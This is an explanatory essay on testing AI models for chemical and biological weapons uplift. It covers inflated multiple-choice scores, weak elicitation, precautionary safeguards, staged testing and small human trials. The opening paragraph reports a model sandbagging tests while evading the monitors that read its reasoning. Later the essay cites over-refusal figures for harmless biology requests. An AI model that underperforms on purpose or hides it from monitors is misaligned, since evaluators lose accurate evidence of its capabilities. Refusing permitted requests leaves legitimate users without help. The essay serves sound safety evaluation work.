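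A model might also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could sandbag on tests without being caught by the systems that monitor its written reasoning. The researchers had pushed the model to evade monitoring, so the result doesn't show that Astra sandbags without such pressure. Still, a lack of suspicious reasoning is weak evidence that a capable model didn't sandbag.

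Anthropic says that getting the most scientific help out of a model is difficult and error-prone, even for expert researchers who have a lot of experience with language models. This difficulty also limits what novices can get from a model, but a determined group could spend longer on elicitation than an evaluator did.

### Why the two errors can't be assumed to cancel

Inflation and under-elicitation cancel out only if they are the same size, and we can't tell from the score whether they are. Suppose a model scores 65% and the cut-off is 60%. If the options might have added 5 to 25 points and poor prompting might have cost 0 to 20, then without either error the model could have scored anywhere from 40% to 80%, which is a range that extends well to both sides of the cut-off.

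Adding more questions narrows the margin of error but doesn't correct either error, because neither is random. A model that exploits long options will do so on new questions too, and a bad prompt will lower every score obtained with it.

Both errors also vary between models and tests. Answer options raise middling scores the most and high scores only a little. Prompting may matter most on tasks that require a lot of reasoning, such as predicting the product of a reaction. Reflection's chemistry test could have had both errors, since Beam was given four options but could not reason before choosing one.

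The error a developer should guard against depends on the conclusion it wants to draw. If it wants to show that a model lacks a dangerous capability, it should focus on elicitation. Inflated scores don't weaken that conclusion, because a model that fails with answer options would presumably do worse without them. If the developer wants to show that a model is dangerous, it should remove the options and cues that inflate scores. Under-elicitation would then only make a pass more convincing.

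### Whether to act before the evidence is clear

Ho and Berg concluded in 2025 that developers' tests did not provide strong evidence that language models can enable amateurs to make biological weapons. The public tests were mostly saturated, and developers disclosed too little about the private ones for outsiders to judge them. Developers may also have an incentive to test too little or under-report, because finding that a model is dangerous brings delays and restrictions.

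Text-based tests also do not address sceptics' main objections. Sceptics point to the need for manual skill and well-equipped laboratories, which are expensive and hard to acquire without attracting attention. A model's score on a virology test is little evidence of whether someone could get access to such a laboratory.

Better reporting would settle some of these disputes. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers disclose details of their tests, how they ran them and how the results informed decisions. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applies this standard to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Disclosing how results inform decisions is especially important for multiple-choice tests, because the same score of 65% can support opposite conclusions under different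 cut-offs.

Despite their criticism, Ho and Berg largely agreed with Anthropic's decision to give Claude Opus 4 a higher level of protection, which Anthropic calls ASL-3. Anthropic had described the move as precautionary and provisional, saying that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible". Under this approach, the developer strengthens its safeguards unless it can show that the model is safe, which reverses the usual burden of proof.

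The case for precaution depends on the difference in stakes. Suppose safeguards are justified whenever the chance of uplift is above 10%. Before running the saturated test described above, a developer should already have safeguards in place, because the chance is 30%. A pass raises it to 32% and a fail lowers it to 4%, so only a fail could change the decision. If safeguards were justified only above 50%, neither result would change it.

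People who prefer to wait for stronger evidence can point to the same arithmetic. When almost every capable model passes, a rule based on "we can't rule it out" covers all of them and no longer separates dangerous models from harmless ones. In the example, 630 of the 927 models that pass give no uplift. The February 2026 laboratory trial also found no evidence that models helped novices through the core sequence, although it was too small to exclude a sizeable effect.

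Safeguards also hinder legitimate users, to varying degrees. Reflection found that Beam responded properly to 97.2% of harmless biology prompts on one test of refusals. It complied with only 81.5% of harmless requests on a wider set of topics.

The most important consideration seems to me to be whether a developer can change its mind later. A company that runs a model on its own servers can add safeguards now and loosen them if a trial finds no uplift. That makes precaution a fairly small burden, which favours acting on weak evidence. The developer of an open-weight model can't change its mind after release. OpenAI noted that it could not add protections to gpt-oss or revoke access once people had downloaded it. A developer that wants to wait for evidence before releasing such a model therefore has to postpone the release.

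### Testing in stages

A developer can't run a laboratory trial on every model, and doesn't need to if cheaper tests can rule some out. It makes sense to run the cheap tests first and continue only with the models they don't rule out.

1. **A multiple-choice screen.** The developer runs it on every new model, with safeguards off and several prompts, and runs it again with the questions deleted to see how much the options give away. The cut-off should be low enough that a dangerous model would almost never fail.
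2. **Free answers.** The model answers the same questions without options, where they still make sense. The drop in its score shows how much it relied on recognising answers.
3. **Protocol work.** The model repairs, adapts and writes procedures, preferably unpublished ones, and experts take the same test under the same grading rules.
4. **Human trials.** Novices work with the model or with only the internet, first on written plans and then at the bench with a harmless substitute.

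The screen saves money only if some models score low enough to skip the next stage. In the example, 93% of models would go on to that stage after the saturated test, and 65% after the harder one. WMDP biology can still clear small or specialised models, but it is no longer much use for screening leading models, and a developer might as well start those with free-response questions.

More stages also mean more chances to clear a dangerous model by mistake. If each of the four stages independently misses 5% of dangerous models, 19% will be cleared at some stage. If all the stages miss the same models, the figure stays at 5%. The early stages should therefore have a very low miss rate, even if this means sending many harmless models on to the expensive later stages.

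Small human trials are poor evidence for ruling out uplift. After its trial with 20 novices, most of whom scored zero, Reflection concluded that neither Beam nor Kimi K3 offers material uplift. But one of the ten people with Kimi scored 56 points. If one person in ten succeeds, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. Reflection's laboratory trials are still at an early stage.

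Larger trials take time. Active Site's 153 participants could each attend up to 156 hours of sessions, or nearly 24,000 hours in total. Developers had released newer models by the time the results appeared, months after the sessions ended. Ho and Berg note that even a trial of this size may overestimate uplift if the substitute task is too easy or the laboratory is already equipped, and underestimate it if participants have less time and motivation than a real attacker.

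A developer can keep provisional safeguards in place to protect the public while a trial runs. It also needs a way to apply the result to later models, such as by running the cheap tests on the trial's model and keeping the scores for comparison. If the trial's model gave novices no measurable help and a new model scores about the same on free answers and protocol work, the old trial is still some evidence about the new model. If the new model scores much higher, the developer needs another trial.
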